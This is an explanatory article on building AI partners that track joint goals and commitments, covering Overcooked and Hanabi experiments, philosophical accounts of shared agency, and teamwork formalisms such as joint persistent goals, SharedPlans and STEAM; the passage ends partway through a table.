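# Building AI Partners That Track Joint Goals and Commitments

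## Joint goals, commitments and task reward

Human-AI coordination research studies how programs and robots work with people on a shared task, such as running a kitchen, carrying a table or writing software. Many of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. This is usually a *task reward*, which depends on the outcome of the task (meals served, points scored) and not on how the partners worked together. The program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

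Some researchers doubt that training a policy on a task reward is enough to make a good partner. Their systems also represent a *joint goal*, an outcome that partners pursue together, each knowing that the others do too. The systems may also represent a *joint commitment*, which binds the partners to that goal, so that each can rely on it and none should drop it without telling the others. They may also track *social intentions*, which are directed at a partner, such as intentions to help, to hand something over or to ask for help. Philosophers and psychologists studied these ideas long before anyone tried to build them into a machine.

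### The cooperative Markov game

The standard mathematical description of a shared task is the cooperative Markov game, which *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits to work by Boutilier in 1996. At each time step the world is in some state. In a kitchen, the state would record where every cook stands, what each one is holding and how many onions are in each pot. Every agent picks an action, and these choices together form a joint action. The state and the joint action determine how likely each next state is, and they also determine one reward for the whole team. In notation:

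G = (N, S, A₁ × … × Aₙ, T, R, γ)

Here N is the set of agents, S the set of states, and Aᵢ the set of actions available to agent i. T gives the probability of each next state, and R(s, a) is the reward for joint action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. All the agents try to maximise the same quantity, the expected value of Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ).

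*An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (2025) explains that each agent in a Markov game can have its own reward function. In a cooperative Markov game, all agents have the same one. Training them with it is called *reward sharing*. Every team member receives the same reward, and nothing else represents the joint goal. No symbol in the line above stands for what a partner intends, expects or has agreed to.

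Most of the later experiments use one such game, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players control cooks in a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, leave them for 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players a reward of 20. A cook has six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is directly ahead.

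The five kitchens in the study pose different difficulties. Cramped Room is so small that the players easily collide. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over a counter works better than walking around it, though this is not obvious at first. Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither player can serve a dish alone, which is an instance of *required cooperation*.

Designers often train an Overcooked agent by *self-play*, with copies of itself as partners. A harder test is *zero-shot coordination*, in which the agent must work well with an unfamiliar partner without any practice together. For one of their agents, Carroll and colleagues placed a learned imitation of a human player inside the environment and treated its moves as part of the kitchen's dynamics. The formalism permits this, so an agent can play well even if its policy treats its partner much as it would a conveyor belt.

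### One kitchen, four cases

Suppose Ana and Ben are cooking in a kitchen with two pots, each holding one onion. They have time to make one more soup if they each carry an onion to the same pot straight away.

Ana and Ben have the same reward, since both get 20 points if the soup is served. They may still go to different pots, Ana to the left and Ben to the right. If time runs out with two onions in each pot, they score nothing despite their shared interest in serving the soup.

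Now suppose Ana and Ben each privately choose the left pot. They have the same goal, but neither knows it. If Ana guesses that Ben is heading right and goes to meet him there, the two cooks again end up at different pots.

If a display over the counter showed which pot each cook had chosen, and each could see the other looking at it, they would not have to guess each other's goals. Ana would know Ben's goal, Ben would know that she knew it, and each could plan around the other's part. For example, Ben could fetch the dish while the soup cooked because he could count on Ana to supply the onion.

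Halfway across the floor, Ben notices that the right pot would be quicker after all. If he and Ana only know each other's goals, he can change his and the display will update, leaving Ana at the wrong pot with an onion in her hands. But if she had asked "Left pot?" and he had said "Yes", he would be at fault if he switched without at least telling her first. The commitment does not make the left pot the better choice, and they may well agree to switch.

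Experimental evidence supports treating these as separate steps. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) distinguish private knowledge, where two people each know something but neither knows that the other does, from common knowledge, where each also knows that the other knows, and so on without end. They argue that coordination needs common knowledge. In earlier studies they review, people imagined themselves as hunters who could meet to bring down large prey or play safe and hunt small game alone. They more often chose to meet when a public smoke signal announced the large prey than when a chain of one-way messages did.

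Nobody can hold an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. De Freitas and colleagues propose that people instead rely on a few layers of *theory of mind* (inferring what others want, believe and intend) and a sense that some events are public. In their second study, participants watched videos of two people learning of an event, then judged a commentator who credited the pair with beliefs nested 18 levels deep. When the two had witnessed the event in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed with the commentator, compared with 17.5% when each had seen it privately. A machine partner might likewise not need to represent endless nested beliefs, provided that it can tell which events are public.

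Committing to a joint goal, rather than just knowing about it, changes behaviour early in life. In *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) had some children agree to assemble a puzzle with a puppet, while others worked on their own puzzle beside it. Children who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it unasked and take over its role when necessary. They were not clearly more likely to report the puppet's cheating or split the rewards equally, so commitment seems to affect only some of children's behaviour at this age.

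### Three accounts of acting together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* uses a case from the philosopher John Searle to distinguish acting together from acting side by side. People scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as part of a dance performance. They act together only in the performance, and Searle locates the difference in their intentions.

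Michael Bratman builds the difference out of ordinary individual intentions. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, takes two people who share an intention to travel to Boston, and lists five conditions:

- Each intends that they travel together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out bundling the other person into the car trunk.
- Each intends that their detailed plans mesh, and that each respond to what the other does.
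- Each intention persists, other things equal, only if the other's does.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

The encyclopedia's example of two people who both intend to paint the house, one green all over and the other purple, shows why meshing plans matter. Helpfulness follows from ordinary consistency. If I intend that *we* reach Boston and I know that you cannot manage your luggage, it would be irrational, given my own plan, not to help you. Bratman offers the five conditions as sufficient for acting together, but leaves open whether other arrangements would also be sufficient.

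In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Margaret Gilbert describes Marta and José walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Marta, unlike a bystander, has the standing to demand that he continue and to rebuke him. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment to endorse a goal "as a body", that is, to act as far as possible like a single agent with that goal. People enter such a commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, and no one can cancel it alone unless the parties have an understanding that allows it. Such understandings are fairly common. For example, two acquaintances who start walking together on Fifth Avenue may both assume that either can stop whenever they like.

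The psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory of shared intentionality, summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, tries to explain how humans came to act jointly. On this theory, partners form a joint agency when each has the goal of acting together and both know this as part of their *common ground*, which is what they know, and know each other to know, about their activity. Each partner has their own role and perspective. Because either may be tempted to leave, they often begin with an explicit commitment, which can be as brief as "Want to?" and "Sure". This commitment entitles each to protest if the other falls short. Tomasello holds that humans are the only primates with these capacities, but other researchers dispute this, citing apparent joint commitments and joint attention in chimpanzees and orangutans.

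Tomasello's account borrows from both Gilbert and Bratman, who disagree about obligation. Gilbert holds that obligations between partners are part of acting together, even when the project is immoral and nobody ought to honour them. Bratman thinks such obligations often accompany joint action but are not essential to it. His counterexample is a string quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe one another nothing. They can still play together superbly because their intentions and plans interlock.

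In Gilbert's counterexample, Marta and José agree to walk to the bank, but each secretly plans to sabotage the walk halfway, Marta by picking a quarrel and José by complaining about his knee. Gilbert says they still have a collective goal, but on Bratman's conditions they share no intention, because neither intends that they get there. Bratman's verdict seems better for predicting what they will do next, and Gilbert's for judging what each could fairly complain about afterwards. A designer may want both, because an AI partner has to predict behaviour and know when it owes someone a warning. Gilbert's rule against leaving unilaterally is the most contested part of her view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many find it too strong, and describes a weaker version in which one participant may call off the plan when circumstances change, and the others go along unless they think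 a mistake has been made.

### What people keep track of unprompted

People seem to register a partner's part of a task without being asked to. *What's Yours Is Mine* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments at Zhejiang University, each with 15 new pairs of strangers. The partners sat side by side in front of one screen filled with small pictures. In the first experiment, one partner had to report whether the display contained an animal, and the other whether it contained a plant. They could not communicate, and a trial succeeded only if both answered correctly. Neither needed to pay attention to the other's category.

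After 360 trials, each person took a surprise memory test alone. They saw pictures one at a time and judged whether each had appeared before. Among pictures that had appeared, people recognised their partner's targets more often than distractors (pictures that neither person was looking for) every time.

| Test | Partner's targets recognised | Distractors recognised | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
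| Experiment 1, animals and plants | 53.5% | 29.0% | 1.19 |
| Experiment 2, everyday artefacts | 76.0% | 43.8% | 1.63 |
| Experiment 3, same day | 59.2% | 41.0% | 0.77 |
| Experiment 3, three days later | 62.5% | 45.3% | 0.38 |

Cohen's d measures a difference in units of the spread between people, and by convention 0.8 counts as large. People were about equally accurate at rejecting new pictures of every kind, so a habit of answering "seen it" to anything in the partner's category would not explain this pattern. In the second experiment they recognised their partner's targets as well as their own.

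The evidence that people attend to a partner's target is weaker. If they do, its presence should delay them when their own target is absent. Li and colleagues found a reliable delay in the second experiment (172 milliseconds) and in the return session of the third (102 milliseconds), but not in the first experiment or the first session of the third.

Li and colleagues take the results as a sign that people represent the task as something "we" are doing. Their design cannot quite establish that. Nobody did the search alone, so the experiments do not separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of having heard a category named as important. An earlier study, *The Joint Action Effect on Memory as a Social Phenomenon* (Wagner, Giesen and colleagues, 2017), did include a solo condition. Its 75 students sorted words both alone and alongside a partner who was responding to a different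 category. Working with a partner improved memory for the partner's words. The benefit appeared even when people could not see or hear the partner respond, and it shrank as the distance between the two grew.

This makes a social explanation much more likely, but it also complicates the "we" reading. Each student in that study responded to their own category, and success did not depend on both getting it right. People may therefore track what a neighbour is working on even without a joint goal. An experiment that varied only whether the partners succeed or fail together would help to settle whether the joint goal matters. The partners in both studies were also human, and people may not give a program the same attention.

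### Explicit representation or learned behaviour

An AI partner could match these human habits in two quite different ways. The first is to store goals and commitments as explicit items that the program can look up and revise. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) does this with a logical definition of joint commitment, the basis of joint persistent goals. The Imagined We model also represents the goal explicitly, but infers it from behaviour, as the goal that a single agent controlling the whole team would be pursuing.

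An AI partner can store its commitments and still be unreliable. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot called Bobby. The first version drops each errand as soon as someone gives it another. An updated version keeps its errands but leaves each one to the last moment, and reaches the shop just after it has closed. The next version schedules its errands but cannot reschedule them, so a long cleaning job at noon prevents it from doing the shopping at two and the dinner at six. All three versions keep some record of what they have to do, but they lack sensible rules for changing it. Van Zee and colleagues try to supply these rules by keeping beliefs and intentions in one consistent database.

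The other way is to train a policy until it behaves like a committed partner, whatever its internal mechanisms. Bratman's theory leaves room for this, because he allows that the more elaborate contents of a shared intention may be only tacit, present as dispositions to respond to the other person, and that different psychological mechanisms might serve the same function. Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025), in *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, go further and argue that some forms of joint action need no complex cognition. Corals, to take an example from De Freitas and colleagues, release their gametes at the same time in response to the full moon, with no beliefs about one another.

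But corals coordinate on one activity, using one cue that evolution fixed, whereas people coordinate on activities their ancestors never encountered, with partners they have just met. A trained policy might wait, help and give warnings in every kitchen it has practised in, and an observer there could not distinguish it from a program that stores its commitments. The two could behave differently with an unfamiliar partner, or when the plan changes while someone is already carrying an onion across the kitchen.

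## What a shared task reward leaves out

Suppose Ana now cooks with an AI partner in Counter Circuit, where passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them around it. She leaves an onion on the counter, but the AI walks past and fetches another from the dispenser. After a few more tries, Ana gives up and carries her own onions the long way round. She makes three soups, the AI makes one, and each player receives 80 points. They would also have received 80 points each if the AI had stood in a corner while Ana made all four soups, or if they had made all four by passing every onion over the counter.

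The task reward depends on how many soups reach the serving area, so it cannot distinguish these three games. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is Helping Whom?* that people may compensate for a partner that is idle or fails to adapt, and that a high team score then hides the partner's faults. This is a problem for evaluation because designers usually compare agents by task reward. It is also a problem for training, because the reward gives an agent little incentive to learn to use Ana's onions if the soup is delivered anyway.

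### Why training can settle on working alone

Two learners that share a reward may miss the best way to earn it. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) illustrates this with the climbing game. Two agents each choose a, b or c without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the number in the matching cell of the payoff table.

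| | Agent 2 chooses a | Agent 2 chooses b | Agent 2 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 chooses c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to choose a. But suppose the agents use Q-learning, in which each keeps a running estimate of the reward for each of its own actions and comes to favour the action with the highest estimate. Early in training, while agent 2 is still trying actions at random, agent 1 averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 from a, −5.67 from b and 1.67 from c, so it learns to prefer c. If agent 2 split its other choices evenly, it would have to choose a more than about 61% of the time for agent 1 to average more from a than from c.

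Once both agents have settled on c, they can still improve a little. Agent 1 may find that b earns 6, and agent 2 may then find that b earns 7. They are unlikely to reach 11, because whichever agent tries a first loses 30.

Matignon and colleagues call (a, a) a *shadowed equilibrium*. An equilibrium is a joint choice that neither agent can improve on by switching alone. Another joint choice shadows it if the worst reward that can follow one agent's switch is higher there. In the climbing game, one agent's switch away from (a, a) can bring the reward down to −30, whereas no single switch away from (c, c) brings it below 0. In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura (2007) trace the difficulty to how the agents estimate the value of their actions. Each reward depends on what both agents did, but each agent credits it to its own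 action alone, so the 11 and the −30 both go into its average for action a.

The cooperative choice can look bad even without a heavy penalty. In an example from *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), two agents get 10 if both take a special action, 5 if both take ordinary ones, and 1 if only one takes the special action. If each agent has nine ordinary actions and its partner chooses at random among all ten, the special action earns 1.9 on average and an ordinary one earns 4.6. If both agents choose at random, they will try the special action together only once in a hundred attempts on average.

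A single controller choosing for both agents would not have this difficulty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a similar game in which such a controller gets the best reward of 10 immediately, while two agents learning separately end up with 4. The separate agents have the same reward function as the controller, but neither has a reason to expect the other to do its half of the plan. A known joint goal or a commitment could give them that reason.

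Other remedies apply to programs that train together. Fulda and Ventura let each agent see the other's actions and store a separate value for every pair of actions. Matignon and colleagues describe an "optimistic" learner that records only the best reward each action has brought, on the assumption that its partner's experiments caused any worse results. This learner provably finds the best joint policy if the game has no randomness. The assumption may be false when the partner is an unfamiliar person, and an optimistic cook might keep leaving onions for someone who never collects them.

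In Counter Circuit, leaving an onion on the counter helps only if the partner picks it up, and a partner that is still exploring rarely does. Carrying the onion to the pot helps whatever the partner does. Biswas and colleagues think this is why trained agents so often work alone. They did not test that explanation directly, and the agents they studied use more complex learning methods than the agents in these small games.

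### Free riding

Sharing a reward can also weaken an agent's incentive to do its part. In *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained simulated predators to chase prey. Some predators shared the reward for every catch, while others were rewarded individually. The individually rewarded predators did better, especially when the prey was hard to catch, the group was large and the penalty for moving was high.

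Suppose that every predator gets 10 points for a catch, that a predator loses 1 point by joining the chase, and that one more chaser raises the chance of a catch by 5 percentage points. Joining then gains a predator 0.5 points on average, which is less than the 1 point it loses. It does better by staying where it is and collecting its 10 points whenever the others make a catch. This is free riding, and if every predator learns to do it, none of them will hunt.

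Overcooked agents aren't penalized for moving, so they gain nothing by idling. But an agent can learn little about its own contribution from the shared reward, since it receives the same 20 points whether it filled the pot or just stood near it.

The hunting result is also a reason not to infer a joint goal from good coordination. A predator rewarded individually gains nothing from another's success, yet a group of them can close in on the prey very effectively.

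### Counting what partners do for each other

Biswas and colleagues wanted a measure of cooperation that did not depend on the score. They translate each recorded game into a version of STRIPS, a planning notation from 1971. It describes the world as a set of true facts and describes each action a by three lists:

- pre(a), the facts that must be true before the action
- add(a), the facts that the action makes true
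- del(a), the facts that the action makes false

When Ana puts an onion on the counter, her action requires an empty counter. It adds the fact "onion on counter" and deletes the fact "counter empty". For the AI to pick the onion up, "onion on counter" must be true, so her action has made the AI's action possible. Biswas and colleagues call such a pair of actions an *interdependence* between a giver j and a receiver i:

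add(aⱼ at time t₀) ⊆ pre(aᵢ at time t₀ + k), where i ≠ j

Two cooks could produce many interdependences by handing one onion back and forth all day. An interdependence therefore counts as *constructive* only if the object also ends up as part of the goal, as the onion does when it goes into a soup the team serves, and does not travel in a loop. This second condition means that the giver never gets the object back in the same state and the receiver has not held it in that state before.

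These conditions concern only objects and actions, not intentions. If Ana puts an onion down because she needs her hands for a dish, and the AI happens to use it a minute later, the pair counts as constructive. A high count is therefore weak evidence that the partners had a joint goal.

The loop condition can also exclude real help. In the extended version of the paper, Biswas and colleagues imagine a rescue team in which a nurse gives a medical kit to a colleague to free her hands, then later takes it back and uses it to treat someone. Holding the kit was a favour, but the kit came back unchanged, so the exchange forms a loop. They solve this by recording in the kit's state that someone had passed it on temporarily. A designer would have to anticipate such favours in each new setting.

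### What trained agents did with people's onions

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents that had been trained with varied simulated partners to earn task reward: FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. The agents played Overcooked with 36 university students in two layouts, Forced Coordination, where cooperation is required, and Counter Circuit, where it is optional. Five of the students took part in a pilot, and most of the 36 had never played the game.

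Besides constructive interdependences, the researchers counted openings, meaning actions by the person that the agent could have built on, such as putting an onion on the counter. The table gives averages for the teams of one person and one agent.

| Agent | Reward, optional | Constructive interdependences, optional | Openings unused, optional | Reward, required | Constructive interdependences, required | Openings unused, required |
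|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

Reward and constructive interdependence had a correlation of 0.81 (1 is perfect) when cooperation was required, but only 0.19 when it was optional. In Counter Circuit, COLE's teams served almost four soups per round with fewer than two constructive interdependences.

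The figure of 0.81 is less impressive than it looks, because counting constructive interdependences in Forced Coordination is nearly the same as counting soups. One cook can reach the onions and dishes and the other can reach the pots and the serving area, so three onions and a dish must cross the counter for each soup. At 20 points a soup, the averages work out at almost exactly four constructive interdependences per soup for every agent. The Counter Circuit result is more informative, because a team there can serve soup with or without passing anything.

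The agents left 70 to 98 percent of people's openings unused in Counter Circuit, compared with 37 to 41 percent in Forced Coordination. Some of these openings were probably not invitations. Any onion placed on a counter counts as an opening, but a cook can hold only one object at a time, so people may put an onion down just to pick up something else.

A test with a scripted partner avoids this ambiguity. In Counter Circuit, the scripted partner placed onions on the counter for the other cook to collect, cook and serve. Over 50 runs, MEP left 76 percent of these opportunities unused, COLE left 89 percent, and HSP and FCP left all of them. MEP's teams averaged 0.83 constructive interdependences, whereas a partner following the same plan would have produced 6.59. COLE's teams averaged 0.60 out of a possible 4.43.

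HSP and FCP also earned no reward with the scripted partner, although they averaged 41 and 23 points with people in the same kitchen. People can cook a soup by themselves when their partner does not respond, but the script could not, which suggests that people were compensating for the agents. Including some partners who cannot compensate may be an easy way to improve testing, because an agent's unresponsiveness would then lower its ordinary score.

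After each round with an agent, the students rated statements on a scale from 1 to 5. In Counter Circuit, "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" averaged 3.33, and "My partner attempted to work with me" averaged 3.31, both slightly but reliably above the neutral 3. Biswas and colleagues conclude that such ratings can mislead, but the students may have had a broader idea of working together, in which a partner that keeps making soup is doing its share.

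### When working alone is the better choice

A partner may have good reason to ignore an onion. When Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both averaged 120 points, but COLE's teams had 10.23 constructive interdependences, compared with 1.82 for HSP's. When the agents were paired with a learned model of a human player, those that exchanged less scored more.

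| Agent, with a simulated human in Counter Circuit | Task reward | Constructive interdependences |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 160 | 4.50 |
| MEP | 140 | 1.05 |
| COLE | 100 | 7.52 |
| FCP | 100 | 6.02 |

Four agents are too few to show that passing objects lowers the score, but these results don't support the idea that more passing would have meant more soup. COLE's results also complicate the shadowed equilibria explanation. COLE exchanged plenty of objects with its own copies, so its training evidently did lead it to a cooperative strategy. It may have learned a way of passing that people did not follow.

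Cooks can also coordinate without exchanging anything. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) gives the example of two players who should not both fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking. They should also keep out of each other's way. A pair that divides the kitchen sensibly could avoid both problems without any constructive interdependences.

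Whether Ana should pass an onion depends on how likely the AI is to collect it. Suppose that carrying an onion to the pot takes Ana and the AI 10 steps of work. Passing it takes them 6 steps if the AI collects it, but 14 if Ana has to come back for it. Passing then saves time on average only if the AI collects more than half of the onions. If the AI leaves 70 percent of them on the counter, Ana is right to carry her own. If she could count on the AI to collect them, because it had agreed to or because it was visibly working on the same soup, passing would be the better plan.

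The measure would therefore be more useful if it accounted for the value of each exchange. In the rescue example, a nurse needs 100 time steps to treat a victim in a burning room, but only 20 if a firefighter has put out the fire. A nurse and a firefighter who ignore each other lose far more than two cooks who each carry their own onions.

### Paying agents to cooperate

Biswas and colleagues also tried using their measure as part of the training reward. They trained new versions of FCP, MEP and HSP for 5 million time steps with the reward

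r = r_task + 0.3 × r_teaming

where r_teaming depends on the number of constructive interdependences. These agents produced more and more constructive interdependences as training went on, while agents trained on the task reward alone hardly changed. The two groups earned similar task rewards.

Biswas and colleagues report only training curves as evidence for the new agents. They did not test the agents with people, so nobody knows whether the new agents would collect more of Ana's onions than the old ones did. An agent could learn to exchange objects with its training partners through a routine that no person would recognise, as COLE may have done.

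Agents also earn the added reward for exchanges that don't save time. The loop condition prevents an agent from earning it by handing the same onion back and forth, but not by sending every onion over the counter when carrying it would be quicker. The similar task rewards suggest that the extra exchanges did little harm, but also little good, at least with the partners used in training. Any benefit would have to come from working with people, which remains untested.

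### Good scores from unpopular partners

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a gap between a team's score and what people thought of their partner. The experiment used Hanabi, a card game in which partners build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints, so each has to work out why the other gave a certain hint at that moment.

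Twenty-nine people played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with Other-Play, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to work with unfamiliar partners. Nobody told them which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), though a study this small could have missed a modest difference. But people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt that it understood them better. The only question on which they had no clear preference was which partner had demanded more mental effort.

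Much of the dislike came from experienced players, while novices rated the two agents about equally. One experienced player scored a total of 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. Another participant said of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and saw little point in continuing to work with it. Giving a hint in Hanabi uses up something the team needs, and the hint is worth nothing if the partner ignores it, as with Ana's onion.

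Siu and colleagues compared only one agent of each type, so their result does not show that people generally prefer rule-based agents to learned ones. SmartBot uses conventions common among human players, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a larger follow-up with 241 participants. Other-Play is trained on the assumption that its partner has also prepared for games with strangers, but people who play Hanabi together often agree on conventions beforehand and discuss the game afterwards. In the follow-up, a team's final score again only weakly predicted which AI partner people preferred.

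## Storing commitments as explicit rules

SmartBot, the Hanabi partner that people preferred, followed hand-written rules for playing one game. In the 1990s, researchers had already written rules about what partners owe each other in any task. An agent that follows these rules stores the joint goal as data. The rules determine when it must keep working, when it may stop, and when it must tell its partners something.

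### The joint persistent goal

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) illustrates the difference between acting together and acting side by side with the examples of a convoy and ordinary traffic. To find out what holds a convoy together, Levesque and colleagues imagine one whose drivers have only individual intentions. Driver A leads driver B home until B recognises the way. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A turns out not to know where B lives, nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off. Even considerate drivers can lose each other. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee that mistake and be afraid to pull over.

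Their remedy is the *joint persistent goal*, a formal definition of joint commitment. Suppose Ana and an AI partner have agreed to serve one more soup. Let p be "the soup has been served" and let q be their reason for wanting it, such as "a customer is waiting". They have a joint persistent goal if three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
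3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q is false, they go on mutually believing that each holds p as at least a *weak goal*.

Mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that it can be mistaken. An agent holds p as a weak goal in any of these cases:

- It believes p is not yet true and wants it to become true.
- It believes p is true and wants the partners to believe this mutually.
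- It believes p can never be true and wants the partners to believe this mutually.

Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, adds a fourth case, for an agent that finds q false and the goal therefore irrelevant.

If partners sometimes learn things separately, one agent may discover that p is impossible before the two mutually believe it. That agent has to stop wanting p at once, so a simpler definition, in which both partners keep wanting p itself until they mutually believe that it is achieved or impossible, cannot work.

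The weak goal solves this problem, and a duty to inform follows from it. Suppose the AI finds the onion dispenser empty while Ana is washing dishes. The AI can't rationally pursue a soup it believes is impossible, so it drops that goal, and strictly speaking the joint persistent goal ends. But the third condition requires the AI to keep a weak goal until the two mutually believe that the soup is impossible, and Ana doesn't know yet. The AI no longer wants to make the soup and doesn't believe that anyone has served it, so only the last of the three cases is left. The AI must want Ana to know that the soup is impossible, and keep wanting this until they both know that she knows.

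The same reasoning applies to success. If the AI serves the soup behind Ana's back, it has to make sure that she finds out.

Under this definition, as in Gilbert's account, neither partner can drop the commitment at will while the goal is still possible and wanted. But Levesque and colleagues allow q to include an expiry date, so partners can agree in advance when the commitment will lapse.

They give two reasons for accepting such a strict bond. A partner who keeps working knows that someone will tell them if the work becomes pointless. And if everyone quit at the first doubt, the project would collapse even when nothing was wrong. But the bond is fragile because it requires mutual belief. If Ana suspects that the AI isn't committed, as she might well after watching it walk past her onions all afternoon, she and the AI have no joint persistent goal, even if the AI believes they do.

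### Plans with separate owners

The joint persistent goal leaves open how partners divide the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, address this with SharedPlans. In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. They have a SharedPlan when:

- they mutually believe in a way of making the dinner, even if it is incomplete
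- each intends that they make the dinner
- each intends that the other succeed in their part
- Kate has a plan for the appetizer, Dan has one for the lasagna, and they have a smaller SharedPlan for the dessert

Most of the plan can be unfinished when they start. Kate doesn't need a recipe for her appetizer yet, as long as she has a way to find one, such as calling her mother. If a step fails later, the plan becomes less complete and they return to planning.

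The theory separates *intending to* do something from *intending that* something happen. Kate intends to make the appetizer, so she has to work out how. She also intends that Dan be able to make his lasagna, which is a social intention. She does not have to plan his cooking, but she must not knowingly form an intention that conflicts with it. If spinach squares would need their only lasagna pan, she has to choose another appetizer. Her intention also gives her a reason to consider helping, for example if Dan's egg whites will not whip when they make dessert.

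Kate can still ruin the lasagna by accident if she doesn't know that Dan's recipe needs mushrooms and uses them all in her mushroom puffs. Telling each other every detail would prevent this, but Grosz and Kraus think it would take far too much communication. They leave designers to decide how much partners should share, based on how much harm an unforeseen conflict would do.

SharedPlans have no separate duty to inform. If Dan finds that he cannot make the lasagna, he still intends that he and Kate make dinner. Telling her would help, so he has a reason to do it. If he abandons the dinner, he loses that reason and will tell her only if another intention leads him to, such as wanting her to cook with him again.

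Grosz and Kraus regard this flexibility as an advantage over the joint persistent goal. The advantage seems doubtful for an AI partner, because people most need a warning when the AI is about to abandon the plan. A designer could address this by giving the AI a standing intention that its partners not waste their effort.

### STEAM: turning the theory into a program

Tambe built a system called STEAM after an earlier program failed in ways nobody anticipated. That program controlled a company of simulated attack helicopters for military training and used a separate coordination plan for each situation. In one run, a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. The developers could add a new plan after each failure, but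 new failures kept appearing as the missions grew more complex.

STEAM replaces these patches with 283 general rules for teamwork. Its basic unit is the *team operator*, a plan that belongs to the team rather than to one agent. Each one has conditions for starting, rules for carrying it out, and conditions for stopping. For example, "Engage the enemy" is a team operator that includes each pilot's own hiding and firing. Every agent also keeps its own copy of the *team state*, a record of what it thinks the team mutually believes.

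To begin a team operator, the leader broadcasts its commitment to the operator, and each of the other agents broadcasts its own in turn. No agent starts until all have committed, so no pilot flies to battle alone. If the replies don't arrive in time, the leader repeats its message. Agents that disagree follow the leader, because STEAM has no way to negotiate.

During the mission, each agent compares what it sees with the operator's stopping conditions. Suppose one pilot spots enemy tanks on the route home. This meets a stopping condition for "fly the flight plan", but the sighting isn't yet recorded in the team state. The pilot therefore broadcasts that the team should stop following the flight plan, and includes the tanks' position and direction, which the others will need to evade them.

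To notice when a member has failed, STEAM needs to know how the team operator depends on each role. A designer can specify that it needs every role, that any one of several roles is enough, or that one role depends on another. Scouting a battle position needs both the scouts and the helicopters that wait for them. If nobody has the scouting role, the operator is unachievable and the team starts a repair, which is itself a team operator:

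1. Each agent looks for a member or subteam able to take over the missing role.
2. It rules out candidates whose existing roles are already critical to the team.
3. A suitable candidate, or the leader of a suitable subteam, announces the change to everyone.
4. The replacement drops any lesser commitments that conflict with the new role.

If no replacement exists, the repair fails too. The company with the crashed scout now recognises that it cannot continue and flies home together.

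### When a message is worth sending

Agents that announced every start and finish would flood the radio, and in a war their messages might also give them away. STEAM therefore compares the cost of sending a message with the expected cost of staying silent. Let B be the benefit of ending a team operator in step, C_c the cost of the message, τ the probability that teammates do not already know the news, and C_mt the penalty if they do not. Sending the message is worth B − C_c, and staying silent is worth B − τC_mt on average. An agent should therefore send the message when

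τ × C_mt > C_c

The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule. STEAM itself uses only the values low, medium and high.

| News | τ | C_mt | Expected cost of silence | Cost of message | Send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint reached, clear weather | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | No |
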